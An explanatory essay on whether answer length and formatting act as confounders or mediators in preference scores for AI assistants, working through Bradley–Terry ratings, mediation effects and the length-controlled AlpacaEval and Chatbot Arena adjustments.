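# Style as a confounder or mediator in preference scores for AI answers

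## Preference scores, style and the causal terms needed

Developers rank and train AI assistants partly on preference scores, which are derived from judgments by people or other language models about which answer is better. Both kinds of judge tend to favour long, neatly laid out answers, so analysts have devised ways to remove the effects of length and layout from the scores, hoping to measure substance. Whether this corrects a bias or discards something useful depends on why such answers score higher, which is a causal question.

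For example, someone with a fever might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, and get two answers. The first, in 80 words of plain prose, says that it is safe for most adults provided that each drug stays within the dose on its packet. The second is 300 words under four headings. It reaches the same conclusion, but adds under the last heading that many cold and flu remedies already contain paracetamol, so anyone also taking one could exceed the daily limit without noticing. Both answers are correct, but a person with a fever may well have such a remedy at home, and only the second answer would prompt her to check.

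She votes for the second answer, but her vote alone doesn't show why. She may have read the caveat, looked at the box in her kitchen and been grateful for the warning, in which case she rewarded content. She may have skimmed, assumed the longer answer was more careful and never reached the caveat, in which case she rewarded appearance. Or the heading may have led her to a caveat she would have missed in a block of prose. In that case the layout helped her, and it is not obvious whether her vote belongs under style or substance.

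### How votes become scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that had gathered some 240,000 such votes by January 2024. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or presses a button for "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute marks because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme. The drawback is that each voter decides what "better" means and gives no reason for the choice.

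To turn votes into a ranking, the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor gets one number, its rating u, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = logistic(u_A − u_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

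Two competitors with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If A wins three votes in four against B, A's rating is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If C also wins three in four against A, C's rating is 2.2 higher than B's, and C should beat B nine times in ten, even if the two have never been compared. Adding ten to every rating changes no prediction, so analysts set one competitor's rating to zero and measure the others relative to it. The formula cannot represent cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

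An ordinary logistic regression estimates the ratings. Each vote is a row with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 if the model on the left won. Nothing in the row describes the answers, so the fever patient's vote raises the second model's rating by the same amount whether the patient chose its answer for the caveat or for the headings. Analysts can add columns that describe the answers, such as the difference in length, and some leaderboards now adjust for style this way.

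A reward model applies the same formula to single answers, whereas the leaderboard applied it to whole assistants. The model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. Training adjusts the network so that logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) matches the choices people made. Because the network learns a general function rather than a fixed list of ratings, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train an assistant to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If headings helped answers win votes in the data, RLHF can reward the assistant for using them.

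Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes judges that mark one answer on its own and judges that get a reference solution to mark against. It defines verbosity bias as a judge's preference for longer answers even when these are not as clear, good or accurate as shorter ones. By this definition, a judge may be showing verbosity bias if it would still pick the 300-word fever answer with the caveat deleted, but not if it picks that answer because of the caveat.

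*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) says the key objective of an LLM judge is to approximate human preferences. If people favour long answers, a judge that also favours them meets that objective, and anyone who wants to correct it needs a standard other than human votes.

### What counts as style

In practice, style features are surface properties that a program can count without interpreting the answer's meaning. *Does style matter?*, a post from LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, uses four: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for layout.

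The list of style features could be longer than four. LMSYS suggests adding words associated with refusals, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, names confidence, emojis and a conversational manner. Confidence is an odd inclusion, because replacing "probably" with "certainly" in a medical answer changes the claim itself. So the analyst already decides where style ends and content begins, partly according to what is easy to count.

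Length and formatting tend to increase together. Headings and bullet points add tokens, and writers rarely put four headings in an 80-word answer. An answer with several parts also needs more words and some way to separate the parts. Training contributes too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows two answers to the same question from one family of models, before and after training on preferences. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one is longer and has numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Because length and formatting are correlated, an analyst who counts only headings will attribute some of length's effect to them.

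### Interventions, confounders and mediators

Even if long answers win more often, lengthening an answer would not necessarily make it win. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) illustrates this kind of mistake with the inference that, because only people who run fast win Olympic gold medals, wearing a gold medal would make someone run faster.

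In an intervention, someone sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, writes this as X := x. The average effect of a treatment is the average outcome with X set to 1, minus the average outcome with X set to 0. For the fever answers, X might be "has headings" and the outcome a win. The textbook calls X and the outcome confounded when setting X to a value gives a different result from observing cases where X happened to take that value.

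The usual culprit is a confounder, a variable that causes both the treatment and the outcome. With arrows running from cause to effect:

length ← caveat → vote

Suppose that voters care only about the caveat. Against some fixed rival, answers that include it win 70% of the time and answers without it win 40%, at any length. Suppose also that 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones include it. Long answers will then win 64% of the time and short ones 46%, an 18-point gap, even though length has no effect on votes. Comparing long with short answers separately among those with the caveat and those without it adjusts for this confounder, and correctly shows no gap in either group.

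Now ask about the caveat instead. What does including it do for an answer's chances? Suppose that an answer which includes it usually gives it a heading, and that the heading helps people notice it:

caveat → heading → vote, and also caveat → vote

The heading is a mediator, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose the caveat adds 10 points directly and another 15 by way of the heading, for a total effect of 25 points. An analyst who compares only answers with the same headings will find 10, because the adjustment blocks the path through the heading. The other 15 points are votes gained because of the caveat, so this time there was no distortion to remove. In a linear model, the total effect is the direct effect plus the product of the effects along the mediated path.

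Economists call a variable a "bad control" when adding it produces "an unintended discrepancy" between a coefficient and the effect the coefficient is meant to represent (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*).

A bad control can enlarge an estimated effect as well as shrink it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulate data in which education affects breast cancer partly through smoking. In the simulation, education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it through other paths. Women with more education have a risk 2 percentage points higher before adjustment for smoking and 13 points higher after it, because the adjustment blocks the one path that lowers the risk. Similarly, if an assistant's extra words irritate voters, adjusting for length would make the assistant look better than it did to those voters.

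Smit and colleagues also warn that odds ratios can shift when an analyst adjusts for a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator, because of how odds combine. This applies to any leaderboard built on logistic regression, including those that use Bradley–Terry ratings, which are log-odds. A change in a rating after style features are added to the regression therefore doesn't by itself show what causal role style has.

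Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator can also depend on which effect is being estimated. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, states the rule: if A confounds the effect of Z on an outcome, then Z mediates the effect of A. If A is an answer's content and Z is its length, the same causal diagram applies to both effects, but someone who wants the effect of length must adjust for content, and someone who wants the total effect of content must not adjust for length.

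Developers of style adjustments have not settled on a causal term for response length. LMSYS calls it a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the win rates that an LLM judge produces, calls it a confounder in some places and an "undesirable mediator" in others. The second label is more transparent because it makes clear that there are two claims, and a causal diagram can show only that length is a mediator, not that it is undesirable.

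In sport, home advantage is a familiar extra term in a Bradley–Terry regression, and few people object to removing its effect, because the fixture list determines who plays at home. The length of an AI answer, however, comes from the model being tested.

### Whether style can come apart from quality

Adjusting for style to isolate quality assumes that length and layout can be equalised without changing anything good about the answers. LMSYS motivates the adjustment with two imaginary models, one that gives factual answers and good code tersely, and another that is less correct but produces long, "flowery" answers in attractive Markdown. Style and substance look easy to separate in this example because one model has all the substance and the other has all the style. The fever answers do not divide this way, since the longer and better-organised answer is also the one with the caveat.

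*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats it as settled that human preference judgments are "systematically confounded by output length". There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim.

Saying more takes more words. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with substantive quality in ways its regression does not account for, as when an answer sets out its reasoning step by step. *JudgmentBench* (2026) makes the same point about its own comparisons. A preference for longer outputs does not identify a length bias, because those outputs may contain more useful analysis. If so, controlling for length also controls, at least partly, for how much an answer says.

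The other reason is that layout can change what people get out of the same facts. Lambert writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is". His *Lecture 9*, from a course on the same subject, describes preference-trained answers as keeping the facts but putting the definition first, followed by headers and numbered lists, which makes the answers easier to read and use. On that view, a heading over the caveat is part of what makes the answer helpful.

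Even Lambert's own printed pair of answers differs slightly in content as well as style. The two contain similar information, as he says, but the later one adds recommendation systems and the risk of misuse, and drops a mention of prosthetics. Zheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered whether LLM judges favour their own writing. They explain that a controlled test was hard to run because one cannot easily rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

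Still, filler exists, and definitions should not exclude it. Zheng and colleagues created some by taking answers that contained a numbered list, having GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and putting the reworded copy before the original. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also distinguishes padded answers from those that are longer because they are complete. Padding makes an answer longer without adding content, but past a certain point, nobody can shorten an answer without removing content.

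The fever answers fall somewhere between these two cases. The caveat needs only a sentence, so a plain answer of about 100 words could have included it, and most of the other 200 words were unnecessary. Someone could write that version and have voters compare it with both originals. The main alternative to adjusting by regression is to have a language model rewrite answers in this way, changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. This works only to the extent that the rest stays the same.

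## Which causal question style control answers

An analyst who asks how style affects votes could have any of three treatments in mind. The first is which model wrote the answer, which is what a leaderboard compares. The second is a change to the length or layout of a given answer, such as an editor might make. The third is an instruction to the model to write more, which a user or developer might give. Style and content have different causal roles in each case.

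| Effect on the vote of... | Length and layout are... | Content is... | For the total effect, adjust for... |
|---|---|---|---|
| which model answered | mediators | a mediator | neither |
| one style attribute, such as length | the treatment | a confounder | content |
| asking for a longer answer | mediators | a mediator (the added information) | neither |

Chatbot Arena picks two models at random before either answers. Answer length therefore cannot affect which models are picked, so it cannot be a common cause of model identity and vote. Some models are picked more often than others, and LMSYS reweights the votes to allow for this, but the argument still holds as long as the choice of models does not depend on the prompt. Other variables, such as date, could still confound the comparison. If a model joined the site late and later visitors asked harder questions, the date would affect both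 which model answered and how well it did. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by giving every model the same 805 instructions.

If the treatment is which model answered, length is a consequence of the treatment. LMSYS calls length a confounder and adds that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", but once the treatment is fixed, there is much less room for interpretation than this suggests. Analysts can still disagree about which consequences a ranking should count, but they are then disagreeing about the estimand, the exact causal quantity they want to measure.

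Dubois and colleagues call length both a mediator and a confounder, apparently in two senses. It is a mediator in their causal diagram, where the model affects the judge's preference both directly and through length, and only this label fits a comparison between models. By "confounder" they mean a feature that predicts preferences for now but may stop predicting them once developers optimise for it, which machine-learning researchers usually call a spurious correlation.

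For the editor, length is the treatment and content is the confounder to hold constant. In the comparison of long and short answers, the caveat was the confounder.

Dubois and colleagues told models to "Answer with as much detail as possible". If a model complies by adding information, that information is part of the request's effect, and adjusting for it would hide some of that effect. They also told models to be concise "while still providing all the necessary information". The two prompts therefore differ in how they treat content as well as length, since the first encourages adding information and the second requires keeping what is necessary.

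### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let M be the model, with M = 1 for the one under test and M = 0 for its rival. Let L be the length of the answer and Y the outcome. Y(m) is the outcome if we set the model to m and let everything else follow, and Y(m, l) is the outcome if we also set the length to l. L(m) is the length of model m's answer if we don't set the length. E[ ] is an average over prompts and voters.

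total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

controlled direct effect at length l = E[Y(1, l)] − E[Y(0, l)]

The controlled direct effect is the effect of swapping one model for another while imposing the same length on both models' answers. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by Robins.

Instead of imposing one length everywhere, an analyst can imagine giving each answer the length that the rival would have used for the same prompt:

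natural direct effect = E[Y(1, L(0))] − E[Y(0)]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, L(0))]

The indirect effect is the change in the tested model's expected score when its answers go from the rival's length back to their own. Defined this way, the natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, credits the definitions of controlled and natural effects to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and to Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, instead defines the indirect effect by keeping the rival as the author and changing only the length, E[Y(0, L(1))] − E[Y(0)]. With that definition, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models but not in general.

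There is no controlled indirect effect, because an analyst can block the path through length by fixing length but can't block the direct path by fixing any variable.

Pearl illustrates the choice between total and direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The total effect measures how much the drug helps when patients take aspirin as they please. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, one needs to know the drug's effect both with and without it. Similarly, someone who will use an assistant without adjusting it wants the total effect, because its usual length is part of what they will get. A developer who can set the length with an instruction will find a comparison at the length they plan to set more useful.

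Another of Pearl's examples gives probably the best causal argument for style control. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, whereas its direct effect is a biological relationship that carries over from one population to another. Dubois and colleagues argue similarly for controlling length. Users think of an evaluation as ranking models rather than models plus prompts, so a score should not change much when someone tells the same model to be brief. This argument works if developers can change length at will without losing anything else of value.

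The controlled and natural direct effects are equal if the model's advantage is the same at every length, but otherwise one can be zero while the other is positive. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the treatment does nothing. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive. The same could happen with the fever answers if only one model includes the caveat about cold remedies, only that model writes headings, and readers notice the caveat only under a heading. The caveat would then win votes if both answers were given headings, but not if neither had them.

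A ranking that reports one style-controlled number per model cannot show such differences. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also warns that when the treatment and mediator interact, the total effect minus the controlled direct effect has no meaningful causal interpretation. In that case, the gap between a model's raw and controlled scores cannot be interpreted as the effect of style, even if both scores are correct.

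Dubois and colleagues say that methods for estimating controlled direct effects inspired their regression. But they ask what a model's win rate would be if its outputs were as long as the baseline's, which sounds more like a natural direct effect because the baseline's length varies from one instruction to the next. The two effects are the same if the mediator is the difference in length between the two answers in a pair. That difference is zero when the baseline competes against its own answers, so zero is both its natural value and the value the analyst sets.

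Robins and Greenland noted that estimating a natural direct effect by experiment would require testing the same people with and without the treatment. This is easier with chatbots than with patients, because a developer can send the same prompt to both models and directly observe L(0), the length of the rival's answer. But the developer still doesn't observe Y(1, L(0)), the vote the tested model's answer would have received if the model had written it at that length.

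### What an analyst must assume

VanderWeele lists four conditions for reading the usual regression estimates as direct and indirect effects:

1. There is no unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome.
2. There is no unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome.
3. There is no unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the mediator.
4. The treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

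A controlled direct effect needs only conditions 1 and 2. Drawing models at random ensures condition 1 but not condition 2, because nobody draws the lengths at random. Goetgeluk, Vansteelandt and Goetghebeur (2008), in *Estimation of controlled direct effects*, warn that a coefficient adjusted for a mediator can be a misleading measure of the direct effect even when the treatment is randomly assigned.

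VanderWeele gives the example of a randomised trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depressive symptoms, but patients who received it also took more antidepressants. The investigators wondered whether the drugs explained the whole benefit. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use suggested that antidepressants made depression worse, probably because people in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement, were both more depressed and more likely to take the drugs. Randomising the therapy could not remove this association, and the regression gave a direct effect of therapy larger than its total effect.

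For AI answers, the prompt is one common cause of length and vote. Some tasks call for long answers, and a model may be particularly good or bad at those tasks. An analyst can record the prompt, but content is harder to measure because counting tokens and headers doesn't show how much information an answer contains. For example, the step-by-step reasoning that LMSYS mentions affects both length and vote, so leaving it out violates condition 2. The model also produces that reasoning, which violates condition 4.

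Measuring content would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) reports a proof that, in most settings, nobody can recover average natural effects from data if the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. VanderWeele says analysts can still estimate controlled direct effects in this case, but not by adding the common cause to an ordinary regression.

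Another condition is positivity, which means that every value being compared occurs in comparable cases. If one assistant always writes at least 100 words more than its rival, no vote compares answers of equal length. A regression will still produce an equal-length score, but the score will depend on the curve the analyst chose to fit. Dubois and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they considered averaging win rates separately over longer and shorter answers. If a model is naturally longer than the baseline, one group may contain few answers, which makes the estimate unstable.

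Dubois and colleagues cite a paper by VanderWeele on controlled direct effects, and that paper is itself about what to do when the assumptions fail. VanderWeele (2011), in *Controlled direct and mediated effects*, derives bounds on the effect for cases with unmeasured confounding. His 2016 review gives a simpler check for a binary outcome. A hidden common cause of mediator and outcome can inflate the direct effect, expressed as a ratio of probabilities, by at most

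B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)

Here γ is the largest factor by which the hidden cause can multiply the chance of winning at a given length, and λ is how many times as common some level of the hidden cause is in the tested model's answers as in the rival's, at equal length. The formula assumes that the treatment does not affect the hidden cause, so for AI answers the hidden cause should represent chance variation in content from one answer to the next. Suppose fuller content can double the chance of winning (γ = 2) and, at equal length, full answers are 1.5 times as common from the tested model (λ = 1.5). Then B = 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. If, at equal length, the tested model beats a third model 60% of the time and the rival beats it 50% of the time, the ratio is also 1.2, so hidden differences in content could account for the whole gap.

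### When content drives length

Two examples with invented coefficients show what can happen when the analyst records the model and the length but not the content. K is the amount of useful content, and M = 1 is the better model. Y measures how much a voter likes the answer, as a numerical score so that ordinary linear regression applies. The terms u and e are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

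In Case 1, writers decide what to say, and length follows:

K = 0.5M + u

L = M + K + e

Y = K + 0.2L

The better model includes 0.5 more units of content on average. More content makes an answer longer, and the better model also adds one unit of length that carries no content. Voters give full credit for content and a bonus of 0.2 for each unit of length.

Switching from the weaker to the better model raises K by 0.5. It raises L by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through K, for a total of 1.5. The total effect on Y is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8. If someone fixes L for both models by adding or removing filler, both get the same length bonus and only the difference in content remains, so the true controlled direct effect is 0.5.

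A regression of Y on M and L does not find this. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

L = 1.5M + u + e

Among answers by the same model, length varies because of u, which is content, and because of e, which is not. The two have equal variance, so an answer that is one unit longer than usual for its model contains, on average, half a unit more content. In regression terms, the covariance of u with u + e is 1, the variance of u + e is 2, and the slope is 1/2. The best linear prediction of content from what the analyst can see is

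0.5M + 0.5(L − 1.5M) = −0.25M + 0.5L

Adding the length bonus of 0.2L gives a predicted Y of −0.25M + 0.7L. The coefficient on length is 0.7, although length itself adds only 0.2 per unit. The coefficient on the better model is −0.25, so it looks worse than its rival after "controlling for length".

To see why, consider two answers of equal length, one from each model. The weaker model usually writes 1.5 units less, so its answer is unusually long for that model. On average, half of the extra 1.5 units comes from extra content. The comparison is therefore between a typical answer from the better model and an answer from the weaker model with 0.75 more content than usual. This turns the better model's real advantage of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.25.

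This is an example of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and among cases that share its value, the causes become associated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Length is a collider here because both the model and the chance variation in content affect it. Cinelli and colleagues draw the same structure, with an unobserved cause of both mediator and outcome, and show that adjusting for the mediator biases the estimate of the controlled direct effect, while the unadjusted estimate of the total effect remains correct. They suggest that a similar bias may explain the "birth-weight paradox", in which smokers' babies die more often than non-smokers' babies overall, but less often among babies of low birth weight. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

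The error can also favour the better model. Suppose the better model writes tersely, so that L = −M + K + e, and everything else stays the same. The true controlled direct effect is still 0.5, but the regression now gives 0.75. When content affects length, a length-controlled leaderboard can therefore underrate wordy models and overrate terse ones.

If the analyst could measure content, two regressions would give the right answer. The first adds K to the original regression and gives coefficients of 0 for the model, 1 for content and 0.2 for length. The model's coefficient is 0 because the model affects votes only through content and length, so this regression is not enough by itself. The analyst would then subtract 0.2L from every Y, which leaves K, and regress the result on M alone. This gives 0.5 as the coefficient of M, which is correct. VanderWeele mentions a family of methods, structural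 nested models, that handle such cases more generally.

### When length brings content

In Case 2, the writer first settles on a length, and a longer answer has room for more content:

L = M + e

K = 0.5M + 0.5L + u

Y = K + 0.2L

The better model writes answers that are one unit longer. At any given length it includes 0.5 more content, and each extra unit of length adds another 0.5. Switching to the better model therefore raises length L by 1 and content K by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the total effect on Y is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. With L held fixed, the switch raises K by only 0.5, so the controlled direct effect is again 0.5.

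This time the regression works. Substituting K into the equation for Y gives

Y = 0.5M + 0.7L + u

Nothing in u affects L, so the regression correctly returns 0.5 for the model and 0.7 for length. The analyst has removed 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 from the better model's advantage. Only 0.2 of this was the bonus that voters give to length itself. The other 0.5 was the value they placed on information in the longer answers.

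Someone who wants to rank models by substance would presumably want to count all the content the better model provides. In Case 1, that content is worth 0.5, which equals the controlled direct effect, but the regression fails to recover it. In Case 2, the content is worth 1.0, but the regression gives 0.5 because it correctly estimates the controlled direct effect. An estimate can therefore be statistically unbiased and still not measure what the leaderboard's reader wants to know.

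The length coefficient is 0.7 in both cases, so its size doesn't show which kind of process produced it. More data of the same kind would not settle the matter either. With normally distributed noise, the models, lengths and scores from Case 1 look exactly like those from another process, in which length comes first:

L = 1.5M + e′

K = −0.25M + 0.5L + u′

Y = K + 0.2L

Here e′ and u′ are independent, with variances of 2 and 0.5. Under this process, the model with M = 1 includes less content than its rival at any given length, so the regression's −0.25 is correct, whereas under Case 1 it is an artefact. To choose between the two processes, an analyst needs a measure of content, an experiment that changes length, or some other knowledge of how the answers were produced.

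### Why logistic coefficients are harder to subtract

In the linear examples, the raw coefficient minus the adjusted one equals the model's effect on length multiplied by the length coefficient. In Case 1 this is 0.8 − (−0.25) = 1.05 = 1.5 × 0.7. VanderWeele notes that this equality always holds numerically for linear regressions fitted by ordinary least squares. It fails for logistic regression.

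The reason is non-collapsibility, the shift in odds ratios that Smit and colleagues warn about. The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio within every subgroup, even without confounding. Suppose that some feature of the answers, unrelated to which model is playing, adds 2 to the log-odds of a win in half of the comparisons and subtracts 2 in the other half, and that the better model adds 1 in both halves. The weaker model then wins 88% of the time in one half and 12% in the other, averaging 50%. The better model wins 95% and 27%, averaging 61%, which is only 0.45 above even odds on the log-odds scale rather than 1.

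A regression that omits the feature therefore gives the better model a coefficient of 0.45, and one that includes it gives 1. The feature is neither a confounder nor a mediator, yet adjusting for it more than doubles the gap between the models. Anyone who subtracted the adjusted coefficient from the raw one would conclude that the feature had lowered the better model's score by 0.55.

This change of scale can hide mediation. If the better model also gains votes through the feature, adjusting for the feature removes that gain and lowers the coefficient, while non-collapsibility raises it. VanderWeele points out that the two effects can cancel, leaving the coefficient unchanged even though mediation is present. The problem shrinks when the outcome is rare, commonly defined as below 10%, but each chatbot in a typical matchup wins nearly half of the time.

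Reporting win rates instead of log-odds helps only partly. In the example, averaging the predicted win rates over the same mix of cases gives 61% whether or not the regression includes the feature. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also reports a win rate, but it sets the length difference to zero in every comparison. If the feature in the example were the length difference, the better model's win rate would then be logistic(1), or 73%, even though neither model tends to write longer answers. The 12-point rise would come from removing the variation in length, which had been deciding many of the votes.

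## Holding style fixed by regression: AlpacaEval and Arena

Two regressions from 2024 have shaped how leaderboards adjust for style. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts the verdicts of an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts human votes. Both predict the winner of each comparison from the two models and the difference in style between their answers. They then report the prediction with that difference set to zero, which is a controlled direct effect if the assumptions hold. The two methods measure style differently, and only AlpacaEval allows the effect of style to vary by model.

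### The AlpacaEval formula

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare the tested model's answer to each of 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answer. In 2024 the baseline and the judge were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

From the start, the benchmark's developers randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers. They didn't adjust for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Dubois and colleagues reconsidered after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, where models could gain from length in ways that human judges would probably not have rewarded. Their regression is

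log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and θ is a model's overall strength, as in a Bradley–Terry model. The two answers differ in length by d, which has standard deviation s. The tanh function is 0.76 at a gap of one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and nearly 1 at three, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length hardly matters. In the last term, which adjusts for the instruction, γ_x is how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects a given model's chances.

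Dubois and colleagues added the instruction term to make the estimates more precise. The term may also remove some confounding, because the prompt affects both length and the verdict.

The controlled score is the win rate that the fitted regression predicts without its length term, averaged over the instructions. Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, its length coefficient φ_m is 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

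The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 30% against model B, then B scores 70% against A. Most other corrections, such as dividing a score by length, would lose these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate each instruction's difficulty once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves existing scores unchanged. Each model therefore has its own length coefficient, φ_m, even though the judge is always the same. If length bias came only from the judge, one coefficient should be enough. Separate coefficients make sense if extra length is worth more in some models' answers than in others', perhaps because one model adds examples and another repeats itself. In that case, φ_m partly measures content, and removing the length term also removes the value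 of that content, as happened in Case 2.

### Short answers that deserve to lose

A dishonest developer could exploit the separate coefficients by leaving intact those of a model's 805 answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so the regression gives length a very large coefficient and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

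They regularised the regression by penalising large values of φ_m. The regression then attributes poor results to the model's strength as far as possible, and only the remainder to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and had no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

The trick deliberately creates confounding by making an answer's length depend on its quality. Similar confounding could arise without dishonesty if a model responds to hard questions with a one-line apology. Those answers are short and tend to lose, so a length adjustment will discount some of the losses. The penalty limits the size of this error, but we cannot tell from the judge's verdicts alone whether an answer lost because of its length or because the model had nothing useful to say and so kept it short.

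Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Truncation raised this score by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The other averages the win rate among answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate among shorter ones. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points, presumably because the few good answers left at full length made up one of the two groups and so counted for half the score. The regression did better than both on the two other tests, sensitivity to prompts about length and agreement with Chatbot Arena.

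### The verbosity test

For the first of these tests, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with a prompt asking for concise answers, a prompt asking for detailed ones, and no such prompt. They call a benchmark "length gameable" if asking for detail greatly raises a model's score. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their win rates, show the odds of winning with the verbose prompt divided by the odds with the concise one.

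| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Controlled win rate, concise to verbose | Raw odds multiplied by | Controlled odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
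| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The adjustment greatly improved the results for GPT-4 Turbo, which could previously beat its own ordinary answers or lose badly to them, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Results for the other models are more mixed. Dubois and colleagues report that the variation across prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to the size of the scores, and the adjustment also raised most scores. In percentage points, the range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. Odds are a fairer comparison when scores start so low, and measured in odds, the adjustment reduced the effect of the prompts for five of the six models. For Claude 2.1, however, asking for detail still doubled the odds of winning.

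It's not clear how much of the remaining variation an ideal adjustment would remove, since the prompts can change content as well as length. GPT-4 Turbo's controlled score fell from 50% to 41.9% when it was prompted to be concise, which could reflect remaining length bias or a fair penalty for what it omitted. A score that stayed the same under every prompt would be hard to manipulate, but it also wouldn't reflect the value of useful detail.

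The adjustment changed the March 2024 leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model that Snorkel had tuned on preference data, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The same pattern would appear if the regression underrated wordy models, as in Case 1.

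### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

To test whether the new ranking was better, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's. Among the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that both put every model in the same order. With so few models, the improvement could be partly luck, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may attend to surface features rather than harder things such as factual accuracy. The higher correlation suggests that the LLM judge gave length more weight than people did, and that the regression removed much of the excess. The correlation cannot show that people give length the right amount of weight, because Arena's voters may also be biased toward longer answers.

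### Models that never write briefly

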